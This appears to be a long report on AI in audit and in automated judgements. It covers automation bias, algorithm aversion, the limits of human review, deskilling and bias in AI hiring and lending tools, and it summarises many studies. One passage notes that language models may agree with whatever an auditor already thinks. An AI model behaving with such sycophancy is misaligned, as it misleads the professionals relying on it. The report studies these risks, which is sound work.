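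In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed about 3% of the same events. The gauges were accurate throughout, so the aid had made students worse at noticing what the gauges showed.

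The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people discount sound advice because it comes from a machine. For example, a firm's AI system might estimate that a wholesaler's unsold sofas have lost £1.2 million in value, and the auditor might accept the managers' figure of £300,000 on the grounds that the model always overstates losses. This is algorithm aversion if the auditor would have insisted on £1.2 million had the estimate come from a human valuer. An auditor exercising professional scepticism would instead test the estimate before deciding how much weight to give it.

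### Auditors who discount an AI system's evidence

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on auditors' aversion to AI. An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the details. The participants were 170 senior auditors from the Big Four, with an average of four years' experience. Each played the auditor in charge of auditing a fictional bank whose managers had probably set aside too little money for bad loans. The audit firm's evidence suggested that this overstated earnings by $28 million. The bank and the audit firm disagreed because the bank had updated the value of the property securing the loans more aggressively than the firm had.

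The researchers told some auditors that the firm's evidence came from its human specialists, and others that it came from its AI system, Amadeus. The evidence and the description of its accuracy and reliability were the same for both groups. The researchers also varied how the bank had made its estimate. In one version, the bank applied market data to all the properties by a uniform method. In the other, its loan officers and credit analysts used their own judgement and a variety of methods. The auditors then proposed an adjustment to the bank's figure.

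| How the bank made its estimate | Average adjustment, evidence from human specialists | Average adjustment, evidence from AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Market data, uniform method | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Staff judgement, varied methods | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank had used the uniform method, auditors asked it to correct 71% of the $28 million if the evidence came from people, but 40% if it came from the AI system. The smaller gap in the second row could easily be due to chance. The published paper also reports smaller adjustments after AI evidence, particularly when managers used relatively objective inputs.

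The auditors did not openly distrust the AI system. Asked whether their firm viewed the source as credible, they gave the AI 5.6 out of 7 and the human specialists 5.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also thought better of the bank's evidence when its method was uniform, whichever source had contradicted it, but this better opinion reduced their adjustments only when that source was the AI. That should worry audit firms, because the bank's managers had chosen the market data, and a uniform method applied to carefully selected data can still give a biased answer.

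The result is well known, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers excluded 29 auditors who had misidentified the source of the evidence or the bank's method. With them included, the finding that the bank's method mattered more when the evidence came from the AI was no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of the participants had ever worked with an AI system on an audit, whereas many auditors in late 2026 use AI every week. The experiment therefore measured how auditors treat an unfamiliar kind of evidence.

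Later experiments have examined what makes auditors more or less averse to AI. In one, described in the University of Kentucky's *Commerford presents "Alexa, audit loan grades!"*, auditors who saw their source make an error then discounted an AI system more heavily than a human specialist. This can be rational, since a program's error may recur in every audit that uses it, but a single error is weak evidence that it will. *Tell Me More?*, a 2022 conference paper, found signs of aversion when the specialist's methods and assumptions came with little explanation. Gies Business (2025) reports work by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford in which auditors' reliance on AI depended on whether the firm described it as adaptive and on how uncertain the estimate was.

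Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, offer a more personal explanation. They ran two experiments with highly experienced auditors recruited through several large firms in the Netherlands, according to Moone (2026), in *Study*. The auditors first ranked their professional skills, and most put analytical thinking near the top and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skill and others about their weakest. Next, in a seemingly unrelated task, they assessed an aggressive discount rate a client's managers had used to value an asset. A valuation specialist always advised that the rate was too aggressive, but relied heavily on AI in some versions and less in others.

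In the experiments reported in *Coping with Changing Skill Requirements* (2025), auditors who had written about their weakest skill gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also rated the specialist as less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusions were the same. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill did not do this. In the second experiment, they gave AI-based advice more weight than a neutral group who had written about what they saw on their way to work. The paper's abstract describes the discounting as defensive, meaning that auditors who feel their profession now values skills they lack protect themselves by thinking less of advice that depends on those skills.

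A few minutes of writing can change how an auditor treats a valuation. But the AI-based advice in these experiments was always good, so they cannot show whether the exercise improves auditors' judgement or just makes them more willing to accept what AI produces. If a firm used the exercise before introducing a faulty tool, its auditors might make more errors of commission.

### Why the findings point both ways

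Other experiments suggest that auditors readily accept help from AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes one in which novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it. Experienced auditors with the AI did best. In *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me*, auditors were more likely to speak up about a problem in the audit when they used a generative AI chatbot, and the effect was larger among those working remotely.

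Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and found evidence that people may underuse good AI and rely too much on poor systems. They may underuse good AI because it is opaque, because they want to decide for themselves or because they distrust the institution behind it.

Part of the conflict comes from the design of the experiments. In Peecher and colleagues' work, the machine's advice was always right, so participants could err only by relying on it too little. Skitka and her colleagues measured what happened when the aid failed, so they could find only over-reliance. The findings also depend on what reliance is compared with. The auditors whom Commerford and colleagues called averse still asked the bank to correct $11.2 million on the AI's evidence, which is a lot of reliance compared with ignoring it. They were averse only compared with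 auditors who received the same evidence from people.

Familiarity probably matters too. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* proposes that aversion partly reflects a general bias against unconventional options. For the auditors in Commerford's experiment, human specialists were the convention. If AI agents become the convention, as EY's plans imply, auditors may start to discount colleagues who disagree with the agent. Even now, aversion is not universal, as Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found none when people online evaluated answers to economic questions.

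How far auditors rely on a tool may depend most on its result. A warning means more work and perhaps an argument with the client, while a clean result lets the auditor move on, so one would expect auditors to discount warnings and accept clean results. Nobody seems to have tested both in the same experiment, but the evidence on warnings fits. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors are less likely to follow up a red flag from a data-analytic test if they had no part in developing the test. The abstract, which Shipman reproduces for North Carolina State University, suggests that auditors feel less ownership of a test somebody else built. Explaining to them how the test was built helped. In a large firm, a central team builds most of the tools, so nearly every auditor uses tools they did not help develop.

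If this pattern is right, the two biases do not offset each other, because an auditor who ignores a sound warning and one who accepts a false all-clear both leave the managers' figure uncorrected.

### Whether human review makes AI safe

Firms usually respond to worries about AI errors by promising a human in the loop, meaning a person who directs, authorises or reviews the system's work while it runs. Auditors seem to agree that human review is needed. In a survey by the software company Caseware, 64% said they should always validate AI outputs they rely on, and 88% saw at least some risk to professional judgement, according to Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*.

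How much human review protects against AI errors depends on how many the reviewer catches. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors leaves 6, and one who catches 30% leaves 14. Firms often report that a person reviewed the work, but readers cannot tell from this how many errors remain.

Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing correct outputs. If they wrongly change 1% of the 980 correct outputs, they add about 10 errors. The better reviewer then leaves about 16 errors, and the worse one leaves about 24, which is more than with no review. As tools improve, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs they could wrongly change, so review becomes more likely to do harm unless they check the source documents before changing anything.

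Rare errors are harder to catch. There is little evidence on this from auditors, but psychologists have measured it in visual search. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task like screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

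If reviewers of AI output behaved in the same way, a tool that got 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong would leave 16 errors after review, and one that got 10 wrong would leave 3. The better tool would still leave far fewer errors, but reviewers would miss a larger share of them, which would offset part of the gain. The larger danger is that firms could overestimate how many errors their reviewers catch. A firm that tested its reviewers on a file in which half the outputs were wrong would expect them to miss 7% of errors in real work, when the true rate might be more than four times as high. Checking a lease is slower and more deliberate than scanning a picture, so the exact percentages will not carry over.

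Time is also short in most audits. Checking 1,000 outputs for three minutes each takes 50 hours. If the budget allows only 20 hours, the reviewer can check 400 outputs. If those are chosen at random and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors in them, about 14 of the 20 errors remain. Choosing the 400 riskiest outputs is better. If they contain 16 of the errors, about 9 remain at the same catch rate. The reviewer could instead spend just over a minute on each of the 1,000 outputs, but this may catch very little, even though it would look like a full review in the audit file.

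Clients add to this pressure. The PCAOB's *2024 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2025) summarises interviews with 272 directors who oversee their companies' auditors. They worried that relying on technology would make auditors complacent, but they also wanted to know how its efficiencies would reduce audit fees over time. Both concerns are reasonable, but they can conflict, because careful review is one of the main costs that remain once AI has done the rest of the work.

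Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied real lending decisions at a company whose loan officers see an AI model's recommendation before deciding on small-business loans. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used more "soft" information, such as an impression of the owner, which is hard to reduce to numbers. They added less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms. The same probably applies to audit review. A manager who has walked round the wholesaler's warehouse is better able than one who has seen only an AI summary of the stock count to notice that the summary makes no sense, because they can compare it with what they saw.

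The experiments with auditors may overstate how well reviewers perform at work. Peecher and colleagues' participants worked on paper, in person and without distractions. These conditions are good practice for research but quite unlike those in the last week before a filing deadline.

Fluent text probably makes errors harder to catch, although measurements of this among auditors are hard to find. A junior who does not understand a lease tends to write a confused memo, so the manager can tell that something is wrong. A language model's memo is just as fluent when it misinterprets the lease. The model may also agree with whatever the auditor already thinks, a bias known as sycophancy. AICPA & CIMA's *Accounting Research & AI* (2026) mentions this risk in accounting and audit research, which was by far the most common use of AI in a poll at a US conference for auditors.

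People can't review AI output if they don't realise it came from AI. Herman (2026), in *AI in accountancy*, describes a trainee barrister whose claim against a London council relied on non-existent court decisions. The trainee denied consciously using AI but admitted that she may have unknowingly relied on AI summaries in Google's search results.

Human review reduces errors when reviewers have time, the original documents and some knowledge that the tool lacks. But it does not justify a general claim that a tool is safe, and naming a reviewer may mainly settle who takes the blame. Firms can estimate their reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in the tool's outputs. Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto baggage scanner screens, which also keeps screeners from getting used to finding nothing. If an audit reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the firm can be 95% confident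 that the catch rate for errors of that kind is between about 46% and 88%, which is a wide range but a better estimate than most firms can give at present.

### How juniors learn to review

Reviewing AI output takes judgement, and auditors have traditionally learned it by doing the work that AI is now taking over. A trainee who has read 300 leases knows what an ordinary lease looks like and notices an odd one. If a model reads the leases from the trainee's first week, the trainee may become a manager who has never read enough of them to question the model's output, and so cannot review it properly.

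Deskilling, strictly, means that experienced people lose skills they stop using. *Generative AI and Professional Judgement* (Chai, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025) adds "never skilling", in which new staff do not acquire the skills in the first place. Never skilling is the greater worry for auditing, because an experienced partner can usually recover a neglected skill with practice, while someone who never learned it may not know they lack it.

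There is good evidence that experience protects against automation bias, but it comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the inexperienced radiologists and about 45% among the very experienced ones. Even the very experienced radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions, but a profession that stopped producing experienced reviewers would lose much of its protection against wrong outputs.

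There is also some evidence that people lose skills quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

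The most detailed evidence in accounting comes from the study that Chai and colleagues were working on for the Scottish institute. ICAS (2026) describes a year of research at Beever and Struthers, a mid-tier UK firm, with a survey of more than 200 accounting professionals, 50 interviews and four case studies, one of which covered the review of board minutes to plan an audit. Of those surveyed, 74% said generative AI sped up their tasks, but only 22% said it had substantially increased their overall work rate. Checking the output may explain part of the difference. Far more respondents worried about errors or wrong decisions (72%) than about their own job security (21%).

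The study warns about over-reliance, skills gaps and weaker training for juniors, but its survey measured what people do and think, not how well they judge evidence. The most common uses were writing emails and editing text (53%) and summarising meetings or documents (46%), and about a third used the AI for spreadsheets and similar work. Most of this is not the routine testing that trainees learn from, so in 2025 the firm could offer little evidence of what happens when AI takes over that testing. KPMG and EY are now building AI agents to do such testing.

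In preliminary findings, Chai and colleagues report that staff had begun to ask the AI questions they might once have asked a colleague, forming what the researchers call an "AI loop". When a trainee asks a manager why a delivery note matters, the manager learns what the trainee does not understand. A chatbot may answer the question just as well, but the manager does not find out about the gap. The project's blog, *Generative AI in Accounting and Auditing*, reports from 22 interviews that juniors, who have the most to learn, had largely driven the firm's use of ChatGPT, while senior staff were more likely to see it as a risk.

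Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose an experiment in which auditors would either complete a task on loan losses themselves or prompt generative AI to do it. The researchers would then measure the auditors' motivation and their judgement in a later task. They predict that the AI group will do worse, because using AI will make them feel less in control and less competent, and so put in less effort. The paper has no results yet, and even a clear result would show only a short-term effect, not whether auditors lose skill over their careers.

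### Fewer trainees, or different ones

Graduates also cannot learn the work if firms stop hiring them. All of the Big Four firms in the UK hired fewer graduates in 2024 than in 2023. Demand for their consulting was weak at the time and firms were moving routine tasks to cheaper countries, so the fall does not show that AI was replacing juniors.

*AI + Fraud* found that audit offices that adopted AI increased their employment by 4.3% on average and shifted towards technical and analytical roles. But this figure covers all staff. An office with 100 people, 30 of them trainees, could grow to 104 by hiring data specialists while cutting its trainees to 25. To test the deskilling argument, we would need to know how many trainees each firm has and how they spend their time.

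Any effect of learning with generative AI on the quality of review will be slow to appear. Someone who joins a firm in 2026 may be managing audits in the early 2030s and signing opinions towards the end of that decade. Today's inspection results depend on managers and partners who learned without generative AI, so they can't show whether learning with it makes reviewers better or worse.

### Redesigning the training

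The usual response to concerns about lost skills is that firms can train people differently. Seethamraju and Hecimovic, of the University of Sydney, interviewed audit firms about deskilling, complacency and the "illusion of competence", in which users mistake a tool's ability for their own. They concluded that firms were prepared to deal with these risks by controlling deployment, making the tool's workings more visible and giving early-career auditors extra training. Their conclusion rests on what the firms told them, which doesn't show that the training works.

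The reply is still partly right, because much routine work was never good training. A trainee probably learns a lot from the first 30 leases and very little from the last 200. A firm could have each trainee read 30 by hand and write down the renewal dates before seeing the model's table. At 20 minutes a lease, this takes 10 hours, compared with 100 for all 300, and comparing the trainee's dates with the table also tests the model. The trainee could then search a table for planted mistakes, which is closer to what a future manager will have to do.

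Managers can also question trainees about their work. Matthew Laurenti of the accounting firm PKF Smith Cooper told Jones and Highley that it is easy to see when trainees have relied too heavily on AI, because they cannot answer questions confidently. He recommends questioning results even when they are right. Another accountant they quote, MacDonald, worries about firms asking junior staff to oversee AI too early. Experiments in which novices with AI outperform experts without it may encourage firms to do so. But those novices did well at finding risks with the AI's help, whereas overseeing AI requires recognising when it is wrong.

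The main obstacle is cost. The firm cannot bill for the ten hours of lease reading, since the model has already made the table. Many trainees also leave soon after they qualify, so other employers get much of the benefit. Clients used to pay for training without noticing, because the trainees' work was part of the audit. A firm that keeps up this training while its competitors cut theirs will have higher costs for about a decade before its reviewers are noticeably better.

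Firms could at least record the skills they may be about to lose by testing their current second-year staff, without AI, on a set of files with planted errors. The results would give them a baseline for the intakes of 2028 and 2030. Firms will not be able to collect this baseline once all second-year staff have trained with the tools.

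## Bias in automated judgements about people, companies and transactions

Algorithmic bias is systematic error that disadvantages some group of people or cases. Reviewers who check an AI tool's outputs one at a time can miss it because it appears only across many cases. For example, a recruiter may find a single CV rejection reasonable, but cannot tell from it that the tool rejects women slightly more often than equally qualified men.

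### Error, inequality and discrimination

The word "bias" has several meanings, which need different evidence. Statistical bias is error that tends to go in one direction. If a lender's model predicts that 12% of self-employed applicants will default and only 8% do, the model is biased against them. A lender with the 9% limit from the first section would refuse many people it should have accepted.

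An unequal outcome is a difference in results between groups, such as when a lender approves 80% of applicants from one group and 60% from another. Statistical bias can cause it, but so can an accurate model if the groups differ in income and debts. Approval rates may also be equal even though the model is wrong, for example if women default less often than men but the model overstates women's risk.

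Whether a practice is unlawful discrimination depends on the country and the date. Most countries forbid an employer to reject someone because of her sex or race, but they differ on neutral rules that have unequal effects. In Britain, a rule that puts one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the organisation can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. US lenders faced a similar "effects test" under Regulation B until the amendments of July 2026 removed it. A lender's model could therefore have broken that regulation in June and complied with it in August, with the same approval rates. (New York City's bias-audit law and the EU's AI Act add duties to test or control such tools, which belong to the later discussion of governance.)

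### How bias gets into a tool

The most familiar source of bias is training data drawn from past decisions. Amazon began building a tool to rate job applicants in 2014 and trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and that Amazon had abandoned it. Engineers had stopped the tool from penalising that word but could not be sure that it would not discriminate by sex in other ways. Current language models are much more sophisticated, but a model trained on a company's past choices still learns the company's prejudices along with its good judgement.

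Many details on a CV are proxies, facts that correlate with a protected trait such as sex or ethnicity. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 100 CVs for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 40 anonymised variants of each, which differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They then asked models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.13 for ethnicity when the CV had none of these details and 0.97 when it listed languages. For gender, it scored 0.47 with none of the details and 0.98 with all of them.

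The 18 models in the study also ranked the groups differently. CVs with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, and those of Malay and Indian women worst. Some markers might be relevant to a job, such as membership of a robotics club, which suggests technical interest. But when Tan and colleagues tested four models on CVs that differed only in the stated language, for jobs with no language requirement, the models still chose the version associated with Chinese candidates most often. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical markers, so their results show how vulnerable the models are, not how often real applicants lose out.

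The outcome that a model learns to predict, called the label, may be wrong. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why a bank's records might show different repayment rates for men and women. Past discrimination may have left women with less money, so that they repay less often. Alternatively, women may repay as often as men but the records may be skewed, which could happen if the bank recorded women's late payments as defaults sooner than men's. In simulations of skewed records, leaving gender out of the model worked well, but only because the remaining information was unbiased. Tan and colleagues' work on CVs suggests that employers can seldom count on having unbiased information.

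Small groups are hard to judge accurately even when every record is correct. Suppose a lender has data on 5,000 borrowers from a large group and 50 from a small one, and 10% of each group defaulted. The lender can be 95% confident that the large group's true default rate is between about 9% and 11%, but the range for the small group is about 3% to 22%. It cannot tell whether the small group's default rate is far below the lender's 9% limit or far above it. It would also struggle to detect bias in its model, because a test on the same 50 people would be just as imprecise.

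Acting on a score can make its errors harder to correct. A lender sees repayments only on the loans it makes, so if a model wrongly rates foreign nurses as bad risks, the lender refuses them and never finds out that the rating was wrong. Hiring algorithms similarly get data only on people whom employers hired, as *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out.

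A lending decision can also help cause the default that the model predicted. A £10,000 loan over three years costs about £313 a month at 8% interest and £372 at 20%, so charging a safe borrower the higher rate makes her more likely to default. *FairSense* (2025) describes another feedback loop, in which rejected applicants try other lenders and the repeated credit checks lower their scores. A model that passes a fairness test at launch may therefore fail it two years later, even if nobody has changed the code.

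### Why measures of fairness conflict

Even with perfect records, a lender may be unable to treat two groups equally in every respect. Suppose it scores two groups of 1,000 borrowers each. In each group, the score flags 60% of the people who will default, and half of the borrowers it flags default.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 200 | 100 |
| Good payers | 800 | 900 |
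| Defaulters flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Good payers flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Share of flagged people who default | 50% | 50% |
| Share of good payers flagged | 15% | 6.7% |

A good payer in the first group is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the second, even if nobody designed the score to do this. Half the flags in each group are right, so the score wrongly flags one good payer for every defaulter it correctly flags. It correctly flags twice as many defaulters in the first group, so it also wrongly flags twice as many good payers there, and that group has fewer good payers.

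Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here the false positive rate is the share of good payers whom the score flags, p is the group's default rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who default, and FNR is the share of defaulters whom the score misses. The false positive rate is 0.25 × 1 × 0.6, or 15%, for the first group and 0.111 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%, for the second. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different default rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only useful exception is a score that never flags a good payer. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a similar proof for scores with many levels.

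The dispute behind this mathematics began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were true, which was possible because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

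Northpointe's measure has a practical argument for it. Suppose our lender equalised the error rates instead, flagging 60% of defaulters and 10% of good payers in each group. Then 60% of flagged people in the first group would default, but only 40% in the second. If the lender treated all flags alike, it would be harsher on the second group than the risk justified.

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a version of this measure, called calibration, with a thought experiment. Everyone carries a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a predictor states that chance exactly. If one room contains more heads-prone coins than another, the predictor's error rates will differ between the rooms, but it is hard to see how the predictor is unfair. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute holds that the argument does not apply to most automated decision systems today. Unlike the chances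 in the coin example, a borrower's exact chance of default is unknown, and a high error rate in one group may be a sign that the lender knows too little about its members.

A lender can also achieve calibration by ignoring information, which *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) relates to redlining, the historical practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose half the residents of a district have a 4% chance of default and the other half 16%. If the lender scores them all at the average of 10%, the score is right on average, but a 9% limit on default risk excludes everyone, including the half whose risk is only 4%. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that we do not consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and questions why algorithms should be different.

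The argument for equal error rates is that reliable borrowers in the first group have a 15% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 6.7% in the second, though they have done nothing to deserve it. This is a real grievance, but enforcing equality can be a poor remedy, and Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The lender could equalise the rates by wrongly flagging 75 more good payers in the second group, which would help nobody. It could also reduce wrong flags in the first group to 6.7% while keeping half its flags correct, but it would then catch only about 53 of the 200 defaulters instead of 120. At £6,000 lost on each default and £600 earned on each repaid loan, the change would cost about £360,000. It would also leave 67 more people in the first group with loans they could not repay. Sharad Goel warns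 of this kind of result in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, where he says that such requirements can harm the groups they were meant to protect.

Statistical parity requires the lender to flag the same share of each group, regardless of who later defaults. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and university admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. It does not depend on labels, so it is more attractive when the records of past performance are suspect. In our example, where the records are correct, the lender would have to ignore that one group has twice as many defaulters.

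Fairness is a social and ethical concept, as Chouldechova stresses, so the formula cannot determine which measure to use. For lending, it seems best to require that a score mean the same for each group and use the relevant information the lender can reasonably get. Unequal error rates are then a reason to investigate. Better prediction would also reduce the conflict. If 80% of flagged people defaulted instead of 50%, and the score still caught 60% of defaulters, it would wrongly flag 3.75% of good payers in the first group and 1.7% in the second, reducing the gap from 8.3 percentage points to 2.1.

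### Experiments on hiring

There is seldom a reliable record of which applicants would have done the job well, so researchers usually test hiring tools with matched applications that differ only in a sign of race or sex. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of models. The researchers gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US job postings, identical except for the name, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The table shows the gaps in invitation rates for five of the models, in percentage points. A minus sign means the model favoured Black names or women.

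| Model | Advantage for White names | Advantage for men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | 0.11 |

No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names or men. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, so this study alone is weak evidence about that generation. But an older University of Washington study adds to that evidence, with three models favouring White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11%. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect that developers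 overcorrected when training the models to avoid bias.

Small average gaps can conceal many changed decisions. Swapping the name changed GPT-3.5-turbo's answer in 1,396 pairs, but 443 of those changes favoured the Black candidate, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average. With Llama-3.1-8B, it changed 3,643 answers, or 15% of the total. Some of this may be general instability. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that systems for ranking CVs could be as sensitive to edits unrelated to race or sex as to edits that signalled them. Instability of this kind still harms applicants, since losing an interview because of an arbitrary edit is no better than losing it because of a name.

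Averages can also hide a disadvantage for people who belong to two groups. In an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious CVs, described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. An employer that compared only men with women and Black with White candidates could miss this, because Black women's better results would partly offset Black men's worse ones. Employers that check only for race and gender bias may also miss other kinds. Iso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, found that recent models had become less biased by race and gender but still showed bias related to candidates' educational background.

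The result also depends on what the employer asks the tool to do, so a tool could give women more interviews and still recommend paying them less. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five mostly older models estimate a salary for each. The estimates were on average 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Part of the difference came from the wording, because the researchers had described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". A test on 300 CVs separated the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns, which accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable.

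Telling a model to be fair does not reliably prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that anti-bias instructions worked in simple tests but failed when the prompt included realistic details, such as the company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Neutralising the patterns of internal activity associated with race and gender worked better, keeping the gaps below 2.5 points, but an employer can do this only with access to the model's internals. Asking a model to give reasons is easier, but when Tan and colleagues did so, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, with increases for some models and decreases for others.

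People who review an AI system's recommendations may pass on its bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates for a job. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two White and two from one other group. For well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice chose a White majority 49% of the time. The figure was 90% when a simulated AI system recommended only White candidates and 9% when it recommended only candidates from the other group. With more moderate biases, modelled on real systems, the figures were 75% and 25%. Under some conditions, the advice influenced even participants who thought it was poor.

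These participants were members of the public, and the candidates were so similar that following the advice did not mean choosing a worse one. Recruiters might resist bad advice more when one candidate is clearly better. But they often have to choose between similarly qualified applicants, and in those cases a small bias in the tool can decide who gets an interview.

### Experiments on lending

Lenders normally score credit risk with conventional models that work from tables of figures, which usually predict defaults better than language models do. They are more likely to use language models to read documents or to support underwriters, who decide on loans. The experiments below therefore test a use that may become common but is not how most lenders decide today.

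Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, took real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each by changing the neighbourhood to a mostly White one with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. They submitted the 8,373 pairs, each with the same applicant finances, to four small open models. Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of those versions and 34.0% of the matched ones. Mistral-7B showed almost no difference.

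When the models refused both versions of an application, they usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version, and this included Mistral-7B. An applicant given more reasons has more to fix before applying again, so a lender that compared only approval rates would miss part of the harm. Instructions against bias did not consistently help, and across the models they widened the gap in the use of "Other", the vaguest reason and the hardest to contest.

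The experiment probably overstates the danger to ordinary applicants. Real lenders had refused all of these applications, so none were strong. The prompt also stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood. A lender could leave this out, but a model might still infer it from postcodes and other proxies.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of fictional mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The main model they tested, Gemma-3-12B, approved both groups at the same rate. But information about race persisted inside the model, and the researchers could reverse nearly all the decisions in some conditions by artificially strengthening that signal at certain points. Both work at the Bank of England but write in a personal capacity.

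Their intervention shows that the signal can affect decisions, although they found no gap in normal use. A lender could still cause a gap to appear by changing the prompt or training the model further on its own files, so it should repeat the test after each such change rather than rely on one successful test.

Tests of Llama-3.1-8B show how much measured bias depends on the task. The model favoured Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test and penalised minority neighbourhoods in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage test. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated their main tests on it and report that, as before, decisions were broadly even across names. A vendor's assurance that a model is "unbiased" is therefore of little use unless the vendor tested it on the buyer's task, with the same information the buyer will give it.

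### Comparing algorithms with the people they replace

An organisation that rejects a biased tool usually goes back to people, who may be more biased. Gao and colleagues compare their models with a field experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Keita and colleagues report that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was 0.14 points, but the two figures are hard to compare because they come from different studies. The employers received full applications and did not know they were in an experiment, while the models read short profiles and answered in one word.

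In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested CV-screening algorithms on data from a large US company. A conventional model, trained on past outcomes, selected applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters chose, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. Another version gave extra credit to applicants from backgrounds about which it had little data. It selected better and more diverse candidates than the recruiters did, probably because it broke the feedback loop in which a model never gets data on the people it rejects.

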